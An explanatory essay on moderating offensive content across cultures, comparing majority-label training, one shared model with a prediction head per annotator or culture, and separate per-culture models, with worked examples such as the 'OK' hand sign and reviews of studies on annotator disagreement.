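# One shared model for many value systems, or a separate model for each culture

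## The proposal and the terms it rests on

Online platforms use machine-learning models to help decide which posts are offensive, but users in different countries disagree about what offends. For example, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* that the "OK" hand sign, thumb and forefinger joined in a ring, means "fine" in the United States and is rude in Turkey. A moderation model that classifies every post with the sign the same way will be wrong for one of the two countries.

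The platform could train a separate model for each culture, or it could train one model for the whole world and adjust the output to the values of the people it serves. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran suggested the second approach in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), first posted in October 2021.

Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gesture*, collected judgments on 25 gestures, including the OK sign, across 85 countries, usually five per gesture and country. All five raters for Turkey called the OK sign "hateful", the strongest category, and its recorded meaning there is a homophobic symbol. All five for Argentina chose "not offensive". For the United States, four chose "not offensive" and one chose "hateful" because of the sign's use by white supremacists. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organization, also added the gesture to its database of hate symbols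 in September 2019, as MPR News reported in *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* (2019).

The raters came from the same United Nations subregion as the country in question, so a rater for Turkey may not have been Turkish. The instructions asked how the gesture is perceived in that country, including by older people and minorities, and told raters to set aside their own opinions. The ratings therefore measure what raters believed about a country's norms rather than their own values.

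### Annotators, labels and the majority vote

A moderation model learns from posts that people, called annotators, have labelled, here as "fine" or "offensive". Developers often ask several annotators to label each post, then train the model only on the label most of them chose, called the majority label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, describes majority voting as a common practice and warns that it can obscure minority perspectives.

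Voting is useful because annotators get tired, misread things and click the wrong button. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four tasks. These errors don't favor any particular answer, so a vote removes many of them. But a vote also removes the answers of an annotator who consistently disagrees because of different values, and the count alone doesn't distinguish that person from a careless one.

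An invented example shows the damage. Three posts, worded almost identically, each consist of a friendly sentence and an OK-hand emoji. Annotators A, B and C take the emoji to mean "fine", while D and E find it offensive. All five rate the first post, but to save money the platform sends each of the other two to only three annotators.

| Post | A | B | C | D | E | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
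| 1 | fine | fine | fine | offensive | offensive | fine |
| 2 | fine | fine | – | offensive | – | fine |
| 3 | – | – | fine | offensive | offensive | offensive |

D and E never change their minds, but the majority label for post 1 doesn't reflect their judgments. Hiring more annotators from the same population would not help. If three in five people read the sign as harmless, a larger panel only makes it more certain that the majority label will match that reading.

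Posts 2 and 3 have a different problem. They are nearly identical, and every annotator who rated both gave them the same label, but one ends up "fine" and the other "offensive" because different people happened to rate them. Three of the ten ways to pick three of these five annotators include both D and E, so a post of this kind has a three-in-ten chance of being labelled "offensive". A model trained on the last column has to fit opposite labels to almost identical texts, and the data no longer includes who rated what, which is the one fact that would explain the difference.

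The real ratings of the OK sign have the same problem. If the fifteen votes for Turkey, Argentina and the United States are pooled, "not offensive" wins by nine to six, even though the raters for Turkey unanimously judged the gesture offensive. Yerukola and colleagues avoid majority voting for this sort of reason. In their main analysis, a gesture counts as offensive in a country if at least three raters put it in any of the offensive categories, or if even one calls it hateful. That rule protects small groups, but it also lets a single "hateful" vote make the OK sign offensive in the United States, where four out of five raters saw nothing wrong with it. Changing the counting rule changes whose judgment is overridden, but a single label always overrides someone's when raters disagree.

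Cultures disagree about more than a few notorious gestures. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts as hate or non-hate. Five annotators from each country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Singapore and South Africa, the pair furthest apart, gave different labels to 26%.

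Some of that gap would appear between any two groups of five people. To check how much, Lee and colleagues shuffled the annotators into random groups 100,000 times and measured how often those groups agreed. Pairs of countries agreed clearly less, on average, than pairs of random groups, so nationality does help predict the label. But when the researchers looked at individual disagreements, the main causes appeared to be different readings of sarcasm and annotators' personal bias on divisive topics, so the remaining 43.8% should not be read as a measure of conflicting values. An annotator who misses sarcasm has misunderstood the text, and a model that learns to reproduce that label learns the misunderstanding rather than anyone's moral values.

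### Value systems and cultures

A value system is a person's or group's stable pattern of moral priorities, as far as it shows in their judgments. The definition is limited to what judgments show because a model never has access to anything else. In the invented table, D and E appear to share a value system, but three posts about one emoji are weak evidence, and the two might disagree about blasphemy or swearing.

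A culture belongs to a population, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a set of shared norms and values. Most of the research uses the word in roughly that sense. Experiments also need a way to decide who belongs to which culture, so researchers rely on proxies they can measure. Yerukola and colleagues use country borders and acknowledge the limitations. Lee and colleagues use nationality and concede that this leaves out much of the variation within each country. Others use language. A result reported for "Turkish culture" is therefore usually about people in Turkey or texts in Turkish.

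The terms "culture" and "value system" are easy to confuse and should be kept separate. A culture can hold several value systems. The American ratings of the OK sign, for example, included both readings. People with much the same moral priorities also live in many cultures. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the error of inferring what an individual will do from what the individual's group does on average. For example, knowing that an annotator is American is not enough to predict how that annotator will label the next post.

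### What the 2021 proposal was

A typical text classifier has two parts. The encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The prediction head, a small layer on top of the encoder, turns that list into a label such as "fine" or "offensive". The encoder is by far the larger part and does most of the language processing, so the head only has to learn to separate the labels.

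An ordinary classifier has one head and learns from majority labels. A developer can instead attach several heads to the same encoder and train each on one annotator's labels. The result is a multi-task model, which learns several prediction tasks on one encoder. Each annotator is a task here, so the five invented annotators would need five heads. Given a new post with the OK emoji, the heads for A, B and C should predict "fine" and the heads for D and E "offensive". Posts 2 and 3 no longer contradict each other, because no head has to learn opposite labels for the same kind of post.

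Davani and colleagues built a model of this design. Their main concern was systematic disagreement between annotators in tasks such as detecting hate speech, which the abstract of *Dealing with Disagreements* attributes to "their individual biases and values". In the discussion, after the experiments, they propose that a model with such heads could serve as one global model whose output adjusts to different value systems, without being retrained for each culture.

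The paper suggests this but does not test it. Its experiments examine how well the model handles disagreement among annotators within a dataset. None of them adjusts a model to the values of one culture and then another, or compares the results with models built separately for each. The paper also proposes using one head for a whole cluster of similar annotators, but leaves this to future work.

The suggestion also leaves a platform that wants the right answer for Turkey to decide which annotators' heads to consult and how much weight to give each. If no annotator reads the sign as people in Turkey do, none of the heads will be suitable, because adjustment can only select from or mix the judgments that went into training.

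This kind of adjustment is called conditioning, which means making a model's output depend on information about whose values to apply. One method is to choose a head. Another is to write the country's name into the model's input, which is common with large language models because it doesn't require changing the model's structure.

### Three options for a global platform

The simplest option is one model that gives everyone the same answer. The developers collect labels from everywhere, reduce them to a single label per post and train on the result. The OK emoji then gets the same verdict in Ankara and in Chicago, and that verdict depends largely on the mix of annotators. This does no harm when nearly everyone judges a post alike, and it spares the platform from working out whose values apply.

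One model conditioned on value systems has a single set of weights trained on all groups' data, along with a signal that identifies which annotator or group each label comes from. The model can then label the OK emoji "fine" for the United States and "offensive" for Turkey. Davani and colleagues had this option in mind, and it is still being studied. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes an entry to a competition that tested whether one system can make locally grounded value judgments for China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. The entry trained a single adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a large frozen model, on data from all three countries. A prompt specific to each country indicated whose values to apply. The stated aim, much the same as in 2021, was to keep what is particular to each country without a completely separate model for each.

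The remaining option is a separate model for each culture, trained only on that culture's data. In current practice, the separate part is often just an adapter, a small add-on to a large model, so a platform stores one shared model and a set of adapters. This still counts as separate training because no culture's examples affect another culture's adapter. Zhang and colleagues use this approach, as does *CoCoA* (2026), a method that trains one adapter for each of ten language settings.

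A platform with separate models still has to decide whose values apply, because somebody or something has to pick the model. Zhang and colleagues use what they call a culture router, which asks the language model to name the culture most relevant to a text, based on its language, expressions and context, and then switches on the matching adapter. If the text fits no culture on the list, no adapter is used. Routing is probably easy for a long post in Turkish, but it is hard to see what the router could go on if the text were only the words "all good" and an OK emoji. *CoCoA* acknowledges the same dependence on routing, so it also tries a single adapter for all ten settings, which needs no routing.

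Conditioning and separate models can give the same pair of answers about the OK sign, and both usually need to know which audience they are answering for. They differ mainly in training. With one set of weights, the model can use what it learns about slang, insults and sarcasm from American posts when it judges a post for Turkey, which should help most where Turkish examples are few. The risk is interference, a loss of accuracy for one group because the shared weights also had to fit another group's data. Zhang and colleagues give interference as a main reason for keeping adapters apart.

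The same choice arises when modeling individual annotators. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023) compares a model trained on majority labels, a separate model for every annotator, and designs in between, including the shared encoder with separate heads. According to the paper, training only on majority labels assumes there is nothing individual to learn about an annotator, while training a separate model for each assumes annotators have nothing in common worth learning. Neither assumption sounds plausible for annotators, and it is not obvious why either should be more plausible for countries.

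Statisticians call the middle ground partial pooling, which means estimating how a group behaves from a weighted mix of its own data and everyone's. Xu and Jurgens find that most of the recent methods for modelling disagreement, including the most successful ones, use partial pooling. However, their survey mainly covers annotators and demographic groups within a dataset. A platform choosing between one conditioned model and a model per culture has to pool across countries and often languages, where how much the groups have in common is itself part of the dispute.

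## A shared model with one prediction head per annotator

The multi-task model in *Dealing with Disagreements* is a simple form of partial pooling, because the encoder learns from all annotators' labels while each head learns from only one annotator's.

### From labels to a loss

Training starts from the annotation matrix, a table with one row per text and one column per annotator. The entry yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to text i, with 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "fine". Most entries are blank because no annotator labels every text. For example, the Gab Hate Corpus contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators checked for hate speech. They filled 86,529 of the matrix's 497,970 entries, about 17%.

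A developer who trains on majority labels reduces each row to a single number. Davani and colleagues keep the whole matrix and use it as follows:

1. The encoder turns text i into a list of numbers, hᵢ. The encoder in their experiments is BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its list has 768 numbers. Every head receives the same list.
2. The head for annotator j computes two scores, one for each label. Each score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant. With the weights in a matrix Wⱼ and the constants in bⱼ, the scores are Wⱼhᵢ + bⱼ.
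3. A softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so pᵢⱼ = softmax(Wⱼhᵢ + bⱼ).
4. Wherever annotator j labelled text i, training compares the prediction with the label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the annotator's actual label. A confident wrong answer costs a lot, and a confident right one costs almost nothing.

The loss, which training tries to make small, is the sum of these penalties over the filled cells:

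L = Σ −log pᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ), over all pairs (i, j) that have a label

In the invented example of the OK emoji, annotators A and B called post 2 "fine", D called it "offensive", and C and E never saw it. Suppose that early in training A's head gives "fine" a probability of 0.8, B's head gives it 0.7, and D's head gives "offensive" 0.4. The penalties are 0.22, 0.36 and 0.92, so post 2 adds 1.50 to the loss. C and E add nothing, whatever their heads predict, because the loss skips blank cells instead of counting them as votes for "fine".

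### What one label changes

Training adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. D's head gave "offensive" 0.4 instead of the ideal 1, so the error is 0.6. This error changes the weights in D's head in proportion to 0.6 times the 768 numbers, then passes back through the head and changes the encoder's weights. The heads of A, B, C and E stay the same because D's label isn't in their part of the loss. Their predictions can still shift a little because they all use the changed encoder's output, so C's head can benefit from posts that C never saw.

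Opposite labels can push the encoder in the same direction. Suppose one of the 768 numbers rises when a text contains an OK emoji. D's head can weight that number towards "offensive" while A's head weights it towards "fine". Both labels then train the encoder to detect the emoji more reliably. Their effects on the encoder conflict if the two heads weight the number in the same way, which is likely early in training or when a head has been trained on too few labels to differ from the other.

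A head with two classes has only 1,538 parameters (2 × 768 weights and 2 constants), while BERT-base has about 110 million. Eighteen heads add 27,684 parameters, or 0.03%. The annotators' heads therefore differ only in how they weight the same 768 numbers. If the encoder's output doesn't capture a distinction that matters to D, such as whether the emoji is a greeting or a taunt, D's head cannot recover it.

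### Three ways to model 18 people

Davani and colleagues compared this multi-task model with two other designs. One was an ensemble, which trains a full copy of BERT-base for each annotator, using only that annotator's labels. With 18 annotators, the ensemble has about two billion parameters, and one annotator's labels have no effect on another's model. This is the same approach as training a separate model for each culture, but applied to individual people.

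The other, a multi-label model, also has a shared encoder, but a single layer on top produces one score per annotator, and a sigmoid turns each score into the probability of "hate". This needs 769 parameters per annotator, about half as many as a softmax head. One score with a sigmoid can still reproduce any of the multi-task model's two-class heads exactly, because a two-class softmax depends only on the gap between its two scores.

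To get a single answer for a post, all three designs take a vote among the predictions for all 18 annotators, including those who never saw the post, because a deployed model has no record of who would have labelled it. The baseline was a one-head BERT-base trained on the majority labels. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest, rotating the test portion, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

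| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (majority labels) | 57.32 | not reported | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |

Voting after training therefore scored about two points higher than voting before training and took almost no extra time. The multi-task model's F1 also varied less across repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.2 compared with 1.2 for the baseline.

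The multi-task model's higher F1 came from fewer false alarms. Of the posts it flagged as hate, 59% were hateful by majority label, compared with 50% for the baseline. But it caught only 60% of the hateful posts, while the baseline caught 69%. The two models classified 1,945 posts differently. In 58% of these, the baseline wrongly flagged a harmless post, often one that contained a slur or named a social group. In 22%, the baseline caught a hateful post that the multi-task model missed, and the reverse happened in only 8%. A platform more concerned about missing hate than about wrongly removing posts might reasonably prefer the baseline, despite its lower F1.

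The ensemble, which trains a separate model for each annotator, scored six points lower than the multi-task model on majority labels and more than two points lower on individual labels, and it took seven times as long to train. Davani and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the uneven amount of data per annotator. Annotators labelled about 4,800 posts on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 3,200, so some of the separate models had little training data.

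This result is not a reliable forecast for cultures, though. The 18 annotators judged posts in one language under one definition of hate speech, and they were unanimous on 75% of the posts, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). When people agree that often, each person's labels help a lot in predicting the others' labels, but they may help less between countries that disagree more or write in different languages.

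The multi-label and multi-task models can represent exactly the same predictions, so the 2.6-point gap between them is harder to explain. Davani and colleagues link the multi-task model's lead to its separate layer for each annotator, but a training detail, such as the loss scale or step size, is a more likely cause. If so, part of the lead over the baseline might also depend on such details.

### Heads with too little data

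The second dataset was GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that 82 annotators labelled for emotions. Its annotation matrix is much emptier than Gab's, with labels in 4% of the cells. Davani and colleagues treated six emotions as six yes-or-no tasks, and the multi-task model did worse than the baseline on four of them. When they kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the multi-task model did better than the baseline on four of the six.

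| Emotion | Baseline, 82 annotators | Multi-task, 82 annotators | Baseline, 53 annotators | Multi-task, 53 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.38 | 39.01 | 41.95 | 42.75 |
| Disgust | 38.79 | 38.31 | 37.72 | 35.77 |
| Fear | 58.96 | 54.97 | 57.68 | 58.58 |
| Joy | 47.80 | 49.53 | 47.45 | 46.26 |
| Sadness | 49.22 | 50.36 | 47.55 | 48.00 |
| Surprise | 40.96 | 38.97 | 39.44 | 40.22 |

The second result is closer to a tie than a win. With all 82 annotators, the baseline averaged 46.0 over the six emotions and the multi-task model averaged 45.2. With 53 annotators, both averaged 45.3, so the gap closed mainly because the baseline got worse. The ranges of scores across repetitions also overlap for most emotions.

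Still, a head can have too little data to learn from. Six annotators had fewer than 100 labels in the training set, and on average only 1.6% of an annotator's labels for fear were positive. At that rate, a head with 100 labels would have one or two positive examples of fear from which to set 1,538 parameters. Some annotators had none. The easiest way for such a head to reach a low loss is to predict "no fear" for every text, and its vote counts as much as any other head's. The shared encoder gives every head a good description of the text, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each head still has to learn from its own annotator's labels which parts of that description matter.

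Dropping the annotators with few labels removes the weak heads, but it also removes the views of 29 people. This is a poor remedy for a platform that wants to serve small communities, because their members are likely to have the fewest labels. Grouping annotators into clusters is another possible remedy.

### Disagreement among heads as a measure of uncertainty

The amount of disagreement among the heads is itself informative. Davani and colleagues use the variance of the predicted labels as a measure of uncertainty. If n₁ heads predict "hate" and n₀ predict "not hate", the variance is n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀)². It is 0 when all the heads agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. With 18 heads, a split of 16 to 2 gives 0.10.

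The researchers applied the same formula to the annotators' real labels and checked how closely the two results correlated. On Gab, the heads tracked human disagreement better than two common measures taken from a single-answer model: the softmax probability of its answer, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and records how much the output varies. The heads also did better on GoEmotions, except for joy with all 82 annotators.

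However, the team also trained a model without a head for each annotator to predict the amount of disagreement directly. Its predictions correlated with the real disagreement on Gab at 0.47, about the same as the multi-task model's. A platform that only wants to know whether people will disagree about a post doesn't need the separate heads. They are useful if it also wants to know who will disagree with whom.

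Even a model trained only on majority labels learns something about how much annotators disagree. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained such models on three datasets of toxic language and recorded the probability each assigned to the correct label during training. That probability rose with the share of annotators who chose the majority label, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45. However, computing this measure requires the correct label, so a platform could not use it on a new, unlabeled post.

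On Gab, uncertainty also predicted mistakes fairly well. It averaged 0.049 when the multi-task model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. The model mislabeled one post declaring that it is OK to be a Nazi. All the annotators who saw the post labeled it hate speech, but only 8 of the 18 heads predicted that label, so the majority vote was "not hate". The uncertainty was 0.247, almost the maximum. Davani and colleagues propose sending posts with such high uncertainty to human moderators.

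The example also shows that the heads can disagree when people do not. Everyone who judged that post agreed about it, but the heads differed because some had learned badly. The variance alone cannot distinguish poor learning from a real clash of values.

### What the 2021 experiments left open

These datasets identify annotators only by anonymous numbers and give no direct way to sort them by culture or moral belief, so Davani and colleagues could not easily have used them to test their idea of a global model. In the tests on majority labels, every head voted, so the scores don't show what happens when a platform consults only the heads that suit its audience.

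The table of Gab results also leaves blank the baseline's score on individual labels. The researchers could have compared the baseline's single answer with each annotator's own label, which would have shown how much an annotator gains from a personal head. Without that score, an F1 of 63.20 on individual labels is hard to interpret, because the annotators were usually unanimous and one answer for everybody would already match most of their labels. The baseline's 57.32 can't replace the missing score because it measures how well the baseline predicts the majority label, which the researchers note is a different task from predicting one person's label.

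### Earlier per-annotator layers

Some networks already had a separate part for each annotator before 2021. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used labels from doctors who examined images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Each doctor labelled only a small fraction of the data. The network modelled each doctor individually and then learned how much weight to give each one, possibly depending on the image. This improved the diagnosis. The aim was still one correct answer, which makes sense for a disease. Giving more weight to reliable annotators would require some other standard if they were judging what counts as an insult.

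*Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2017) proposed adding a "crowd layer" to an ordinary network. The network first computes one set of class probabilities for a text or image. The crowd layer then uses a small matrix for each annotator to convert these probabilities into a prediction of that annotator's label. With two classes, each matrix has four numbers. Missing labels don't affect the updates, just as in the multi-task model. After training, the developer removes the crowd layer and uses the shared probabilities as the best estimate of the true label.

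The crowd layer can learn that D says "offensive" too often, or that someone mixes up two classes. But with two classes, each annotator's prediction depends on a single shared number, the probability that the post is offensive. The model must therefore rank posts in the same order for every annotator, or in exactly the reverse order, so it can't represent one person who minds the OK emoji but not swearing and another who minds swearing but not the emoji. Separate heads can represent both people because each head takes all 768 numbers as input. For modelling value systems, the main advances of the 2021 design are these heads and the decision to keep them after training.

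In their 2026 survey, Xu and Jurgens divide the field into three families. Latent-truth models assume one correct label and treat disagreement as error. Task-based models, including the multi-task model, treat each annotator as a separate task. The survey lists the crowd layer under both families. The third family represents each annotator by a list of numbers that a shared network takes as input. Xu and Jurgens consider this family better suited to datasets with thousands of annotators and few labels from each, and they name difficulty with such datasets as an important limitation of task-based models.

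### Newer tests of per-annotator heads

BERT-base is a very small model by 2026 standards, so its 2021 scores are weak evidence of how well current systems detect hate speech. Researchers have since tested the design on other data, but again with fairly small encoders. None of the five studies below used a large language model with a head for each annotator.

The largest comparison had mixed results. Belay and colleagues tested a multi-task model with one head per annotator on 15 datasets for sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages, and scored it against majority labels. For the two English datasets, they took the per-annotator scores from earlier papers. On the other 13, the multi-task model beat the majority baseline eight times. The differences were often large in both directions. The model scored 57.8 against the baseline's 41.7 on emotion in Oromo, but 33.0 against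 50.3 on sentiment in Moroccan Arabic.

Two of the eight wins are weak evidence that the heads help. They came on sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese, where the baseline's F1 was 23.5 and 26.5, about what a model would get by giving every text the most common label. Without these two datasets, the heads won six times out of eleven.

In the same experiments, the multi-task model beat an ensemble of separate models on eight of the 13 datasets. This favors shared training over separate training, as the Gab result did, but much less decisively.

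Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) got worse results in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*. They entered a slightly modified version of the multi-task model in a competition on predicting disagreement, with four datasets. It scored lower than a single-headed BERT on all four, with F1 scores of 46 against 47, 58 against 78, 77 against 88, and 41 against 74. The low score on the last dataset is unsurprising, because most of its 819 annotators were missing from at least one of the training, development and test sets.

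The score of 58, on Arabic tweets that three people labelled for misogyny, is more troubling. The annotators described themselves as a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man, and all three labelled every tweet. Of these datasets, this one comes closest to representing a small group with known differences in outlook. Vitsakis and colleagues suspect that 657 training tweets were too few and that the annotators' labels pulled the shared encoder in conflicting directions. The second explanation fits the training losses, since the total stayed fairly level while those for individual annotators swung widely.

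Poor training may also have contributed. On the dataset where both BERT models scored below 50, a much simpler classifier based on word counts reached 86.

In another test, separate models beat a shared encoder with one head per annotator. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, used arguments that four annotators had labelled with the human values each argument appeals to, such as achievement or personal security. They predicted each annotator's labels and counted an argument as disputed if the predictions differed. Separate models identified disputed arguments with an F1 of 36, and one model that received the annotator's number along with the text scored 32. The shared encoder with four heads scored 25. Its heads agreed with each other far too often and found 22% of the real disputes. All three methods did worse than random guessing, which scored 51.

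A model that predicted disputes directly reached 70 on the same task, whereas on Gab the direct approach and the heads had performed about equally. Part of the gap may come from the training data, which Homayounirad and colleagues could balance with paraphrased examples only for the direct approach. The annotators were also interpreting other people's arguments, so their disagreements were not necessarily about their own values.

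How a system combines the heads also matters. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained 106 heads on HateXplain, a dataset of posts that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. They averaged the heads' probabilities to get one answer per post. Overall accuracy was 68.8%, nearly the same as the 69.1% of a model trained on majority labels. The averaged heads were more accurate than that model on posts where the annotators all agreed (82.6% against 80.1%) and less accurate on disputed ones (54.5% against 57.9%).

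The averaged heads gave their wrong answers an average probability of 50% on posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with 71% for the majority model. This lower confidence helps in deciding which posts a person should check, although averaging heads that disagree always moves the result towards the middle.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to the model can't repair contested labels, and that annotation has to change. Their experiment is too narrow to support that. Some heads had as few as 50 training posts, and averaging all 106 heads amounts to another vote, which can erase a minority view even if individual heads have learned it. The researchers acknowledge the problem with averaging. A fairer test of what the heads have learned would compare each head's predictions with its own annotator's labels.

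Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, also averaged the heads, using safety ratings of chatbot conversations and of AI-generated images. They scored each model by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Per-annotator heads reached 0.70 on the conversations and 0.58 on the images, slightly ahead of majority-label training at 0.66 and 0.57. The researchers' own method, which groups annotators by characteristics such as age and ethnicity, reached 0.76 and 0.68. But that method was given the group each rating came from, while the averaged heads produced the same prediction for everyone. The comparison shows that it helps to know who is judging, but not how well the heads would have done with the same information.

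## What a prediction head learns about an annotator

A head can predict an annotator's labels accurately without capturing anything about that person's values. If someone flags nearly every post out of habit, a head that flags nearly everything will score well. Platform operators who want to adjust to different value systems therefore need to know why their annotators disagree, as well as how often.

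### Four reasons to disagree

Two people may label a post differently because they have different moral priorities, for example if one minds blasphemy and the other minds insults. They may share priorities but differ in strictness, so that one flags mild cases and the other only flagrant ones. They may also read the text or the instructions differently, or one of them may not be paying attention.

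The reason annotators disagree affects what kind of model the platform needs. If they differ in strictness, one shared score with a separate cut-off for each audience is enough. If they have different priorities, the model needs different weights, which heads can supply. If people in two countries understand the same words differently, the shared encoder may not represent the local meaning, and then no head can recover it. Careless labels are best thrown out.

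An annotator's values are not always easy to separate from their labeling habits. A lenient annotator may believe in free speech, or may just click "fine" when in doubt.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) similarly distinguishes between annotator error, ambiguous instructions, and judgments that depend on implicit values, beliefs or opinions. It recommends retraining or filtering annotators to address error, and writing better instructions to address both ambiguity and subjectivity. Better instructions can help annotators interpret the task more similarly, but a platform that wants to preserve differences in values should not write instructions that settle those differences.

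Annotators often seem to read the same text differently. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements and sorted them by cause. They corrected mistakes and set aside answers that could both be right. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because people had interpreted the comment differently. Errors explained 2% to 21% of disagreements, depending on the question.

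### An example with two features

Suppose the encoder describes each post with two numbers instead of 768. One is 1 if the post contains an insult and 0 if it doesn't, and the other does the same for blasphemy. The head adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, here called the bias, and flags the post if the total is positive:

score = w₁ × insult + w₂ × blasphemy + b

This example uses three new annotators, not the people who judged the OK emoji. A has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −0.5. B has the same weights and a bias of −1.5. C has weights (0, 2) and a bias of −0.5.

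| The post contains | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5, fine | −1.5, fine | −0.5, fine |
| Only an insult | 0.5, flag | −0.5, fine | −0.5, fine |
| Only blasphemy | 0.5, flag | −0.5, fine | 1.5, flag |
| Both | 1.5, flag | 0.5, flag | 1.5, flag |

A and B differ only in strictness. They give insults and blasphemy equal weight, but B flags a post only when it contains both. The platform could reproduce B's labels from A's scores by raising the cut-off from 0 to 1. C has different priorities from A. A gives the same score to a post with only an insult and a post with only blasphemy, but C flags one and not the other, so no cut-off on A's scores would reproduce C's labels.

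Annotators A and C both flag every post that contains blasphemy, so their labels differ only on posts that contain an insult and no blasphemy. If the platform had asked C only about blasphemous posts, training could have fitted C's labels with two zero weights and a positive bias. The resulting head would be perfectly accurate on those posts, but it would also flag every insult, even though C doesn't mind insults.

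B and C are just as easy to confuse. They disagree only about posts that contain blasphemy but no insult, so without such posts a lenient annotator looks the same as one who doesn't care about insults. A head can capture an annotator's values only if the labelled posts include cases where those values affect the label.

Even labels on all four kinds of post don't determine the weights. Someone with weights (3, 1) and a bias of −0.5 would give the same four labels as A, despite caring three times as much about insults as about blasphemy. Posts with a mitigating feature would help tell the two apart. If an apology lowers everyone's score by 1, this person still flags an insult with an apology but not blasphemy with one, while A flags neither.

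Real annotators can also be equally strict on average and still disagree about particular cases. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) gave 57 people a moral questionnaire and had them rate YouTube comments about six celebrities in public scandals, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). They used the questionnaire to divide the annotators into a group of 41 and a group of 16 who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups gave an average rating of 2.03, but the smaller group was harsher on comments about the television host Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and milder on comments about the former kickboxer Andrew Tate (1.66 against 1.78).

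The two groups' ratings differed significantly for four of the six celebrities. This result probably overstates the evidence, because the test compared pooled ratings and each person contributed up to 210. A few unusual people in a group of 16 could produce gaps of this size.

### What labels alone cannot settle

Suppose another annotator has A's weights but never recognises an insult, perhaps because the insults are in unfamiliar slang. The insult feature is always 0 for this person, so their labels match C's on every post in the table. The two annotators would have identical heads, even though C accepts insults and this annotator misses them. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

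Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always makes the worst possible choice. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because they can be just as simple. An observer therefore has to make assumptions about how people turn wants into actions.

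Most annotators probably click the label they mean, but it is much less safe to assume that they all understand a post the same way. Researchers can check this by asking a second question. Lo and colleagues asked annotators whether each comment attacked or defended the celebrity before asking how acceptable it was. Agreement was 0.50 on the first question and 0.22 on the second, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Different readings therefore seem to explain some of the disagreement about acceptability, though probably not all of it.

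Carelessness can be hard to spot because careless annotators can be predictable. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that on subjective tasks, spammers are often less random than other annotators. If someone clicked "fine" every time, a head trained on their labels would predict them perfectly. Filters that treat unusual labels as spam can also remove honest people with minority opinions.

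*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical method for telling systematic disagreement from spam. The method recovered most of the true labels for a minority group with a quarter as much data as the majority. But it was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by 4.22% on average as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%.

### Separating strictness from priorities

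Psychologists and education researchers have long had models that estimate a rater's strictness separately from the thing they rate. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use one for hate speech. The model describes how a rater chooses between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of the more hateful answer, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the less hateful one. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the survey question, α the rater's threshold, and τₖ the threshold for that step on the scale. A strict rater has a low α. This formula fits A and B, whose scores always differ by the same amount, but not C. To find raters like C, the researchers add a term for each combination of rater and target group.

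They tried this on nine large language models that rated social media comments. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human. After the researchers allowed for this overall strictness, 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group still showed a significant shift. For example, every model was stricter about comments targeting Muslims than its overall strictness predicted. These results concern language models rather than people, but the same method could test whether prediction heads differ in more than strictness.

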